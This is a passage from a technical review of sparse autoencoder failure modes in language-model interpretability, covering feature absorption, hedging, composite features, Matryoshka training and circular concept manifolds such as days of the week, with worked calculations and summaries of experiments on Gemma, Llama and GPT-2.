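Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gives for a word. They set the feature for the correct letter to zero and the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words starting with that letter. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, the edits had a substantial effect on average, but they completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones. The edits worked better with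 the narrower dictionaries, where absorption is less common, but the letter features in those dictionaries were also better detectors overall.

Absorption might also explain some of the substitutions in Llama, where steering with a pigeon feature produced "American robin" and steering with a tennis feature produced "soccer". If the pigeon feature had absorbed a general "bird" direction, steering with it would promote other birds too. The same could be true of the tennis feature and sports. Nobody appears to have tested this, but one could train a probe for the general concept, remove the probe's direction from the feature's decoder direction, and steer again.

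### A theory in which training gets stuck

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, offer a different explanation. They start from the superposition hypothesis, with non-negative strengths and directions of length 1 that overlap only slightly. They also assume that concepts occur independently and that each is almost always absent. Two concepts then hardly ever occur together, so the loss is approximately a sum over single concepts:

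$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{j} M_j\,\|w_j - \hat{w}_j\|^2$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, $\hat{w}_j$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $M_j$ depends on how often and how strongly the concept occurs alone. The formula has no sparsity penalty because sparsity comes from the activation function, as in TopK.

Training on this loss can get stuck. Suppose two concepts have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, one feature is active on both, and a second feature is never active. The best decoder direction for the active feature is the average, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. With that direction fixed, small changes to the encoder don't reduce the loss either. If both concepts have a weight of 1, the total error is 1, although two separate features would reduce it to 0. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every division of the concepts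 among features that gives at least one feature several concepts, as long as some encoder can produce that division.

Tang and colleagues' result on absorption concerns general concepts, such as "dog", that include narrower ones, such as breeds. If one encoder can give each general concept a single feature that is active on all its narrower concepts, another encoder can give one breed, such as the Border Collie, its own feature and leave the "dog" feature inactive on it. They conclude that hierarchies produce absorbed patterns in which training can get stuck.

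The theorem shows that an absorbed solution is possible and that training might stop there, but unlike the argument from the sparsity penalty, it does not show that training favours that solution. Its assumptions also fit hierarchies poorly, because a general concept cannot be independent of a narrower one that implies it. The theorem treats "dog" as a group of breeds without a direction of its own, whereas in the first-letter experiments there is a shared direction, which the specific feature absorbs.

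Better optimisation should reduce absorption if the cause is training getting stuck, but it could make absorption more common if absorption lowers the loss. In the artificial data with four concepts, the absorbed solution had a lower loss than the correct one, which supports the second explanation. Training may still get stuck in more complex cases.

Tang and colleagues' remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some features towards concept directions, which must be known in advance. On artificial data with 1,000 concepts, it raised the share of concepts that a TopK dictionary recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. On CLIP image embeddings, where the average embedding of each image class stood in for a true concept, anchoring 30 features raised the share from zero to 24.1%. These figures do not measure how much absorption remained.

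### Fault or efficient code

Absorption is a good solution if the aim is to store activations with few active features. The reconstruction is just as accurate, and anyone who knows that "short" starts with S can still work out the letter. *HiPACE* (2026) takes this approach and examines when absorption is the most efficient way to represent a hierarchy. It uses "absorption" for a somewhat different case, in which one shared "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear.

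Suppose that $k$ of these specific concepts are present and that each has a part of size $\alpha$ that it does not share with the others. Using only the shared feature adds $k\alpha^2$ to the squared error but saves $k-1$ active features, each at a cost of $\lambda$. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This matches the threshold in *HiPACE*, which is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five when $\alpha = 0.5$. A high penalty can therefore make a dictionary lose the specific concepts even if training works perfectly.

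Chanin and colleagues nevertheless consider absorption a fault because it misrepresents the model. Gemma used the S direction to spell "short", but the dictionary represents that direction with one feature on most S words and another on "short". Tracing how the model spells would therefore require the general feature and an unknown number of word features. Such gaps would matter more in a feature meant to detect bias or deception, to use their examples. The researchers also suggest that absorption could help discover hierarchies, because it leaves a recognisable pattern. The general feature's encoder vector points away from the specific concept, while the specific feature's decoder direction includes the general one. However, other causes could produce a similar mismatch.

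Absorption is a problem for ablation and steering. An experimenter who wants to remove "starts with S" needs a feature that is active whenever the model uses the concept, but training favours absorption because leaving that feature inactive in some of those cases makes the representation sparser.

### How far Matryoshka dictionaries help

Matryoshka training discourages absorption because it requires the first few features to rebuild the activation without the later ones. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the early features and "short" is not. If the S feature is inactive on "short", the early features rebuild nothing, and the squared error at that stage is $\|s+t\|^2 = 2$. If it is active, the error is $\|t\|^2 = 1$. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss and removes about $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1.7. That would be an extreme penalty, since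 an ordinary SAE with $\lambda = 2$ would keep the feature for a concept of strength 1 at zero.

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2, with nested groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. They compared these dictionaries with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries of the same size. The figures are for dictionaries with an average of 40 active features per token.

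| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The reduction in absorption is far too large to be noise, and the Matryoshka dictionaries explained only two percentage points less variance than ordinary ones. They took about 50% longer to train. Their nearest decoder directions were also less similar, which suggests that pressure for sparsity creates part of the overlap between features in ordinary dictionaries. With more active features per token, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions harmed its predictions about equally for both designs. The additional variance that ordinary dictionaries explain may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

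Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption of the seven designs, and that their advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. The two research groups overlap, so this confirmation is not fully independent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead uses artificial data in which the true concepts are known. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered these concepts best, despite poor reconstruction. Their performance dropped when very few features were active, apparently because many features had permanently stopped activating.

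It is less clear how much Matryoshka training improves interventions. Bussmann and colleagues report better results on two tests that ablate features for one concept and measure the effect on probes for others. But Chanin found that scores on both tests can get worse as an SAE trains, and advises against using them. The RAVEL tests, which measure whether an intervention can change one fact about a city without changing others, provide better evidence. Matryoshka dictionaries also did best on these in SAEBench, and one of the RAVEL scores was among the few that Chanin found could distinguish similar dictionaries.

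The protection does not apply to a general and a specific feature in the same nested group, since neither has to work without the other. A commenter on the forum post announcing Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark also questions the assumption that a narrow dictionary will represent general concepts perfectly. Narrow dictionaries can instead merge correlated concepts, a problem known as hedging.

Two 2026 papers try to reduce absorption further. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts word co-occurrence patterns during training and reports less absorption in Pythia and Gemma 2. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) train a Matryoshka dictionary repeatedly, each time keeping the encoder vectors of the features that contribute most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, 197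 features remained as a fixed core for new dictionaries. Dictionaries built on this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries, but labels predicted their activations much less well when few features were active. In the main experiments, the core features did not count towards the limit on active features, which by itself reduces the pressure to absorb. The overall trends were similar when they did count. Finding the core took seven full training runs, but later dictionaries can reuse it without repeating those runs.

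## Features that merge concepts occurring together

If a dictionary has too few features, two concepts that often occur together may have to share one, and its decoder direction then tends to include both. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. A composite feature represents a combination of concepts, such as "blue square", and can appear even in a dictionary with plenty of features. Both are forms of entanglement, because one feature carries several concepts, and steering it changes all of them.

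### How a feature picks up a second concept

Here is a constructed example. Concepts A and B have directions $u_A$ and $u_B$, which have length 1 and are at right angles. B occurs only alongside A, in 40% of A's cases. The dictionary has one feature for both concepts, and its activation is always 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. If its decoder direction is $u_A + m\,u_B$, it rebuilds A exactly, and the average squared error on texts with A is

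$$0.6\,m^2 + 0.4\,(1-m)^2$$

A feature for pure A has $m = 0$ and an error of 0.40. The error reaches its minimum of 0.24 at $m = 0.4$. The reconstruction then always contains the wrong amount of B, but squared error penalises an occasional large error more than frequent small ones.

Steering this feature by $\alpha$ always adds $0.4\alpha$ of B. If only A is present, ablating the feature changes the activation from $u_A$ to $-0.4\,u_B$, leaving a negative amount of B. If both are present, ablating it leaves 0.6 of B. The feature is active exactly when A is present, so the label "A" describes its activating texts perfectly but doesn't indicate the feature's effects on B.

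If B can also occur without A, the decoder's constant vector can supply B at its background rate. The feature then only has to make up the difference when A is present, and the best amount of B is

$$m = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The mixture therefore depends on the correlation between the concepts. If B is less common when A is present, $m$ is negative and ablating the "A" feature adds some B, so an experimenter would see one concept replace another. The effect would be small for a rare B, since a negative $m$ cannot exceed B's frequency in texts without A in magnitude. Nobody seems to have checked whether this effect explains any of the reported substitutions.

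### Experiments with two known concepts

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single feature on artificial activations containing two concepts, A and B, whose directions were at right angles. A was present in 25% of the samples, and they varied how often B accompanied it.

| Relation | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only |
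| B requires A | 20% | 0% | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | A plus some B, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

The signs match the formula. In the independent case, the constant vector contained B at a strength of 0.2, also as expected. When B requires A, the formula gives 0.2 instead of a quarter because it assumes that the encoder ignores B. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction and there are no offsets, the best proportion is 0.24.

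A higher sparsity penalty helped only when the correlation was positive. In that case, a feature that includes some B also activates when B occurs alone, which makes the representation less sparse. This extra activation doesn't happen if B never occurs alone, or if the feature contains a negative amount of B.

The researchers also calculated the loss for every mixture of two concepts, A and B, where B occurs only with A. When A occurred alone in 30% of samples and with B in 10%, the loss had a single minimum, at which the feature mixed both concepts. A feature for A alone would therefore have a higher loss, so better optimisation would not remove the hedging.

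With a second feature, the SAE had as many features as concepts and no longer merged the two correlated concepts (hedging). It recovered both exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with a low sparsity penalty. However, if one concept occurs only when the other does, the second feature replaces hedging with absorption.

### Hedging in language models

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an existing feature contains part of a concept that has no feature, giving that concept its own feature should remove that part from the existing one. They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 features to a copy of it, and trained both versions on another 250 million. They then measured how the original features' decoder directions differed between the two versions:

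$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of original features and $\delta_i$ is the difference in direction for feature $i$. $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of this difference that lies in the space of the new features, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. The comparison uses decoder directions because absorption would mainly change the original features' encoders.

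Tests in a middle layer of Gemma 2 used dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. Measured hedging was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer and fell as the dictionaries grew, but it never reached zero. The choice of layer made little difference. Dictionaries trained with BatchTopK had more hedging than those trained with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages positive mixtures.

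The effect falls steeply as dictionary size increases, which is good evidence of hedging because the theory predicts it. The effect that remains in the largest dictionaries is harder to interpret, because random directions are a weak control. Even without hedging, training on real activations could move the old features along the same common directions that the new features use. A stronger control would use 64 features from a separately trained dictionary.

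In one example of this mixing, the researchers added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it became active on stylesheet references in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction was active on "rel", an attribute that web pages mainly use to link stylesheets. Steering the "rel" feature in the original dictionary would presumably have promoted stylesheets too, although "rel" can also link other kinds of file.

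### The wrong number of active features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE also mixes correlated concepts when it has enough features overall but too few can be active at once. The paper's smallest experiment has five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. The first concept is positively correlated with the other four. With an average limit of two active features, the SAE learned all five concepts correctly. The researchers then started an SAE from this correct solution and lowered the limit to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each acquired some of the first concept. When the correlation was negative, they acquired a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they acquired none.

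A larger experiment used 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. With a limit of 5, every feature was a mixture. With a limit of 18, some features were mixtures but many were correct. Starting with too high a limit and lowering it to 11 during training gave the correct features, but starting too low and raising it left many features wrong.

These mixtures lower reconstruction error. At a limit of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 true directions had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

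Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum if some inputs contain more concepts than the limit allows. Their proof covers a TopK SAE without offsets that uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. If $\varepsilon$ is the amount of concept $j$ mixed into the feature for concept $i$, the slope of the loss at the correct solution is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(E)\,\mathbb{E}\left[m_i m_j \mid E\right]$$

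where $E$ is the event that both concepts are present but the limit excludes the feature for $j$, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the concepts' strengths. The slope is negative, so mixing in some of concept $j$ lowers the loss.

The proof does not fully explain the experiments. The researchers say that the sign of the mixture follows the correlation, but because strengths are positive, the formula always favours a positive mixture, even for unrelated concepts. The trained SAEs, however, did not mix uncorrelated concepts, and they learned negative mixtures for negatively correlated ones, probably because they had a constant vector that could supply each concept's background rate.

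To find the right limit on active features for language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average overlap between decoder directions, ignoring its sign. Features that share parts of the same concepts should overlap more, and in the artificial data the overlap was lowest when the limit matched the true number of active concepts. For a middle layer of Gemma 2, they estimate the right limit at about 200 to 250 active features. Probes that use only a few features to detect known concepts also worked best near the point where overlap starts to rise sharply as the limit falls.

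Most public dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined have fewer than 100 active features per token, and the Matryoshka results in the previous section used 40. If the estimate is right, many of the dictionaries used for steering contain mixed features. They suspect this helps explain the poor steering scores in AxBench, though they did not test steering. A feature that mixes several animals, for example, could push the model towards dog, cat, bird and fish at once, a state that no ordinary token would produce.

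The estimate is also uncertain. In one layer, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of limits, and low overlap isn't necessarily correct, because the model may store related concepts in overlapping directions. There may also be no single right limit, since at 750 the pattern of overlaps suggested that some features were active too often and others too rarely. The best limit also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 features for the 50 artificial concepts, it fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. Even at that limit, the features contained parts of the concepts that had no feature of their own.

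### Features for frequent combinations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's worked example shows how hedging can be replaced by a composite feature. Concept A occurs alone in 40% of samples and with concept B in another 40%, and B never occurs alone. The SAE has two features, but only one can be active per sample. With one feature for each concept, the squared error is 0.40. Changing the "A" feature to a mixture of six parts A and four parts B lowers the error to about 0.15. The error falls to zero if one feature represents A and the other represents the pair, with the direction $(u_A + u_B)/\sqrt{2}$, although the SAE then has no feature for B alone.

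Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already argued that the sparsity penalty rewards such features. Suppose that two common concepts often occur together, a third is rare, and the dictionary has three features. It could use one for each concept. Or it could use one for the first common concept alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair, with none left for the rare concept. If every concept has strength 1 and the directions are at right angles, the pair feature saves about $0.59\lambda$ each time the pair occurs, as the "short" feature did in the absorption example, while omitting the rare concept costs about $1-\lambda$ each time it occurs. Ignoring the slight shrinking of activations under the penalty, the combination lowers the loss if

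$$0.59\,\lambda\, p_{\text{pair}} > (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{rare}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair has to be about 15 times as common as the rare concept. Differences that large are ordinary in text. The two common concepts don't need to be correlated, as long as they occur together often enough.

Till uses this to question the usual account of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which a larger dictionary split into features for "the" in different branches of mathematics. They suggested that small dictionaries summarise many fine-grained concepts in the model. Till argues that the model may represent only "the" and the topic, and that larger dictionaries have room for more combinations of the two.

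As a remedy, Till proposed penalising similarity between decoder directions. One reader tested a version of this penalty on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 with about the same number of active features, but this doesn't show whether the features represented simpler concepts. The penalty could also push decoder directions apart when the corresponding directions in the model do overlap.

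### Breaking features into parts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

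Many of the results are easy to interpret. The direction of the "Einstein" feature divides into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The "Rugby" feature has parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and the "Android operating system" feature has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. If these parts affect the output, steering with the Android feature could make the model mention California, which the feature's label would not explain. Leask and colleagues did not test this.

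To check the decompositions, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, against 20% expected by chance. The test is fairly easy, however, because the wrong options were random features, so recognising one part, such as science, might be enough to pick out the Einstein feature.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these parts leave out much of what distinguishes the features. The shared parts may also have different causes. In the Einstein feature, the capital E part could result from absorption, since the name always starts with that letter. The German part could come from the SAE's tendency to merge concepts, or the model itself might represent Einstein close to Germany. Splitting the decoder direction into parts doesn't show which explanation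 is right.

In a second experiment, Leask and colleagues took features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. The 657 features unlike any in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed. Features that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice, but they could replace the existing ones. Some resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect of a combination.

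Training a sparse autoencoder to activate few features at once can encourage it to merge concepts that occur together. For example, with three colours and three shapes, six features can represent all nine coloured shapes, with two active each time. Nine features can represent each coloured shape with only one active, so a larger dictionary may replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square". Steering with that feature cannot change the colour without also promoting the shape, even if the model represents the two separately.

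### Comparison with absorption

The table extends a comparison by Chanin and colleagues. The entries for composite features and interventions follow from the calculations in this section and the previous one.

| | Hedging | Composite feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error, when a concept has no feature available | One active feature costs less than several | A general feature can stay silent when a specific one is active |
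| Relation between the concepts | Correlation, positive or negative | Frequent occurrence together | The specific concept implies the general one |
| Trace in the encoder | The feature responds to both concepts, with opposite signs if the correlation is negative | The feature responds to the combination | The general feature responds negatively to the specific concept |
| Trace in the decoder | The same mixture as in the encoder | The sum of the concepts | The specific feature includes the general concept |
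| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | Usually more combinations | More absorption |
| Effect of steering | Also adds or removes some of the correlated concept | Adds every concept in the combination | The specific feature also adds the general concept |
| Effect of ablation | Changes the correlated concept even where it is absent | Removes every concept in the combination | The general feature has no effect where it is silent, and the specific one removes both concepts |

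Hedging gets worse as a dictionary gets smaller, whereas absorption gets worse as it gets larger. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, because its first group of features is in effect a small dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of a specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight could make the two effects cancel. This worked almost perfectly in artificial data with one general concept and three equally common specific ones. When the specific concepts occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general concept's cases, no single weight suited all three. The most common one still showed slight hedging, and the rarest showed slight absorption.

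On Gemma 2, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries, including in detecting concepts with a single feature. But one of the improved scores came from a test that Chanin later advised against using, and none of the tests involved steering the model's output.

### Whether a dictionary can be wide enough

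The artificial experiments suggest that using at least as many features as there are concepts would prevent hedging, but no one knows how many concepts a language model has. Chanin and colleagues think that real dictionaries are almost certainly too small. Even the largest ones leave part of the activation unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues found features for some chemical elements only in a larger dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* makes the same assumption in its standard test, which has 16,384 known concepts but dictionaries of only 4,096 features. None of the five SAE designs it tested was perfect, but the benchmark also includes hierarchies and overlapping directions, so its results do not show how much of the error comes from hedging.

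Additional features do not necessarily go to missing concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the size of a dictionary as a budget of $N$ features. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has a reconstruction loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it receives $n_i$ features, training should choose the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

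Suppose one concept is 100 times as common as another and equally strong. Another feature that removes 2% of the common concept's initial error reduces the loss twice as much as a feature that removes all of the rare concept's error. The rare concept therefore gets no feature until such small improvements run out. This calculation assumes that each feature serves one concept and that the directions of different concepts are at right angles. Composite features break the first assumption, and Till's argument suggests that they would compete for the same limited number of places in the dictionary.

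Unlimited width does not solve the problem either. A reader of Till's article pointed out that an SAE with unlimited features and data could achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity. It could do this by giving every distinct activation its own feature, the most extreme form of splitting. Each feature would then combine all the concepts present in one activation.

Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For steering, a small dictionary could work better for a common, general concept such as punctuation, because a larger one might split it into several features. A large dictionary could be better for a rare concept that a small one would omit or mix into other features.

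## Concepts that need more than one direction

Absorption, hedging and composite features arise when a dictionary misrepresents concepts that each have their own direction in the model. But some concepts may not have a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, keep the usual assumption that an activation is a sum of concepts, but argue that some concepts occupy a plane or a larger space, where different values of the concept point in different directions. If these values form a curve or a surface, researchers call that shape a manifold. The best-known example is the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle.

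### The weekday circle

Two directions can describe any set of points in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for concepts that do not split into simpler ones. They call a concept reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it separates into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never present together, like breeds of dog. The two coordinates of a circle meet neither condition, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are usually present at once.

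To find such concepts, they grouped the features of GPT-2 dictionaries by the similarity of their decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months also did this in Mistral 7B.

They then asked Mistral and Llama 3 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. However, Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 questions correctly, and Llama 3 only 29.

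### Adding one day to another

Suppose that the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that neighbouring days are about 51.4° apart. With Monday at zero degrees, the first three days have the directions

$$m = (1,\,0), \quad t = (0.62,\,0.78), \quad w = (-0.22,\,0.97).$$

The dictionary has one correctly labelled feature for each day, with that day's direction. If an experimenter steers "Wednesday" by 1 on a text about Monday, the activation becomes

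$$m + w = (0.78,\,0.97) \approx 1.25\,t$$

This vector points exactly in the Tuesday direction but is 1.25 times as long as it should be. If the model determines the day from the vector's angle, it will behave as if the text were about Tuesday, even though the steered feature is not faulty and neither it nor the text has anything to do with Tuesday.

Monday remains the nearest day up to a strength of about 0.45, Tuesday is nearest from there to 2.25, and Wednesday is nearest only above that. Llama's tennis feature also produced soccer before tennis, but nobody has shown that sports lie on a curve.

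Ablation can have the same effect if the dictionary represents the circle with features along its axes. Tuesday then consists of 0.62 units of a feature pointing at Monday and 0.78 units of a feature at right angles to it. Ablating the second feature leaves $(0.62,\,0)$, which is the vector for Monday at 62% of its normal length.

This is an idealisation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1. The uneven spacing alone would matter little, since the sum of equally long Monday and Wednesday vectors would still fall within 8° of Tuesday. But days may also differ outside the plane, which is a more serious problem. If Monday and Wednesday each have their own component there, the steered activation contains both components and nothing specific to Tuesday.

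### Between the days

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to steer Llama 3.1's activations from one day of the week to another. One follows a straight line between the average activations for the two days, and the other follows a smooth curve fitted through the averages for all seven. The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. In some tasks, near the middle of the line, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any expected answer.

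These results support the example only in part. In the idealised circle, the straight line would also pass through the angles of the days in between. Steering along a straight line can produce something unexpected, but it doesn't reliably produce the intermediate day. The comparison favours the curve, because the researchers fitted it through the averages for the intermediate days. They also intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where the model may already represent the possible answers more separately.

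To test whether the points between the days represent anything in the model, Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes at each point affected a later layer, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day. These regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes, so a Tuesday vector that is somewhat too long should still count as Tuesday. Steering in this layer would then have little effect until the activation crossed a boundary, when the output would change to a neighbouring day.

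Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it equally far outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The circle therefore seems to hold seven separate states. However, days of the week are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a continuous concept such as colour. The logits for the day names also caused part of the sensitivity pattern.

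Even when a circle is visible in a model's activations, the model may compute with something else. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 computes which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These neurons represent a sum by its position in cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. When the researchers transferred the result of the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model's probability rose for both 14 and 114. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small. An experimenter who did not know about the cycles could not explain why the probability of 114 rose.

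### How features cover a curve

An SAE has no unit for a circle, only features with one direction each. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which features can represent a manifold:

- In capture, one small group of features rebuilds every point, and only their proportions change.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own region, and features for different regions are rarely active together.
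- In dilution, many features with overlapping regions are active at each point, and no small group is sufficient.

The sparsity limit encourages features to divide the curve into patches. Suppose that a concept can take any position on a circle and that only one feature may be active at a time. With $N$ equally spaced features, the average squared error, as a share of the squared radius, is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

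This is 6.4% for 7 features, 1.7% for 14 and 0.4% for 28. Adding more features always helps a little, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports the same for an artificial circle. A sparse autoencoder could therefore keep adding features for a common circular concept.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each sample contained four of the 48 shapes. TopK dictionaries came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of features covered different parts of a shape, and when more were active, many redundant features were active at each point.

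They then trained dictionaries of five designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 and measured how well a limited number of features could rebuild known manifolds, such as days, colours and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they used more features, well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of years, most dictionaries had some features that were active on years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Steering a final-digit feature would presumably promote one year in each decade.

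The way SAEs work may explain part of this result. A circle occupies two dimensions, but feature activations cannot be negative, so rebuilding a circle centred on the origin requires at least three features. But reconstruction levelled off well after three features, so this constraint does not explain the whole effect.

They suggest that manifolds explain several earlier disappointments with SAEs. If a feature covers only one patch of a curve, steering it pushes the activation off the curve, and a label based on that patch misses the larger concept. Differences between dictionaries trained on the same model could also reflect different ways of dividing up the same curve. This is plausible, but their steering experiments moved between average activations and did not test steering individual SAE features. Curvature also can't easily explain why a trained vector steered better than SAE features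 in AxBench, because both methods push the activation along one straight direction.

The work also suggests that decoder similarity is an unreliable way to find related features. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, cosines between decoder directions failed to group the features correctly. Measures based on which features are active together worked better. Two features could therefore belong to the same curve, and affect the same concept, even if their decoder directions don't overlap much.

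### What each SAE design assumes

Whether a feature can isolate a concept depends on the rule the encoder uses to activate it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design therefore assumes concepts have a particular geometry and misses concepts arranged differently. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active also depends on the activations of the other features, which allows more flexible boundaries based on angle. But TopK gives every input the same number of active features, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

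On the weekday circle, a "Monday" feature with a threshold of 0.8 is active on Monday, whose reading is 1, but not on Tuesday, whose reading is 0.62. If Tuesday is twice as strong, its reading becomes 1.25 and the "Monday" feature is active too. Steering "Tuesday" to 2 would have the same effect. In a TopK dictionary with one active feature, however, only the "Tuesday" feature would be active, no matter how strong Tuesday is.

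Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane, at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features detected an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 score on an inner cluster never exceeded 0.5. In another test, on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it used more active features than the cluster had dimensions.

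A proposed alternative, SpaDE, uses features that respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. Its best features detected both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly, and it also did best on activations from an image model. But SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and those tests used only concepts that never occur together. Bhalla and colleagues show that when several concepts are present, each learned point has to represent the whole combination, much like a composite feature. On Llama 3.1, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with about 84% or more for the ordinary designs.

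### A separate code for combinations

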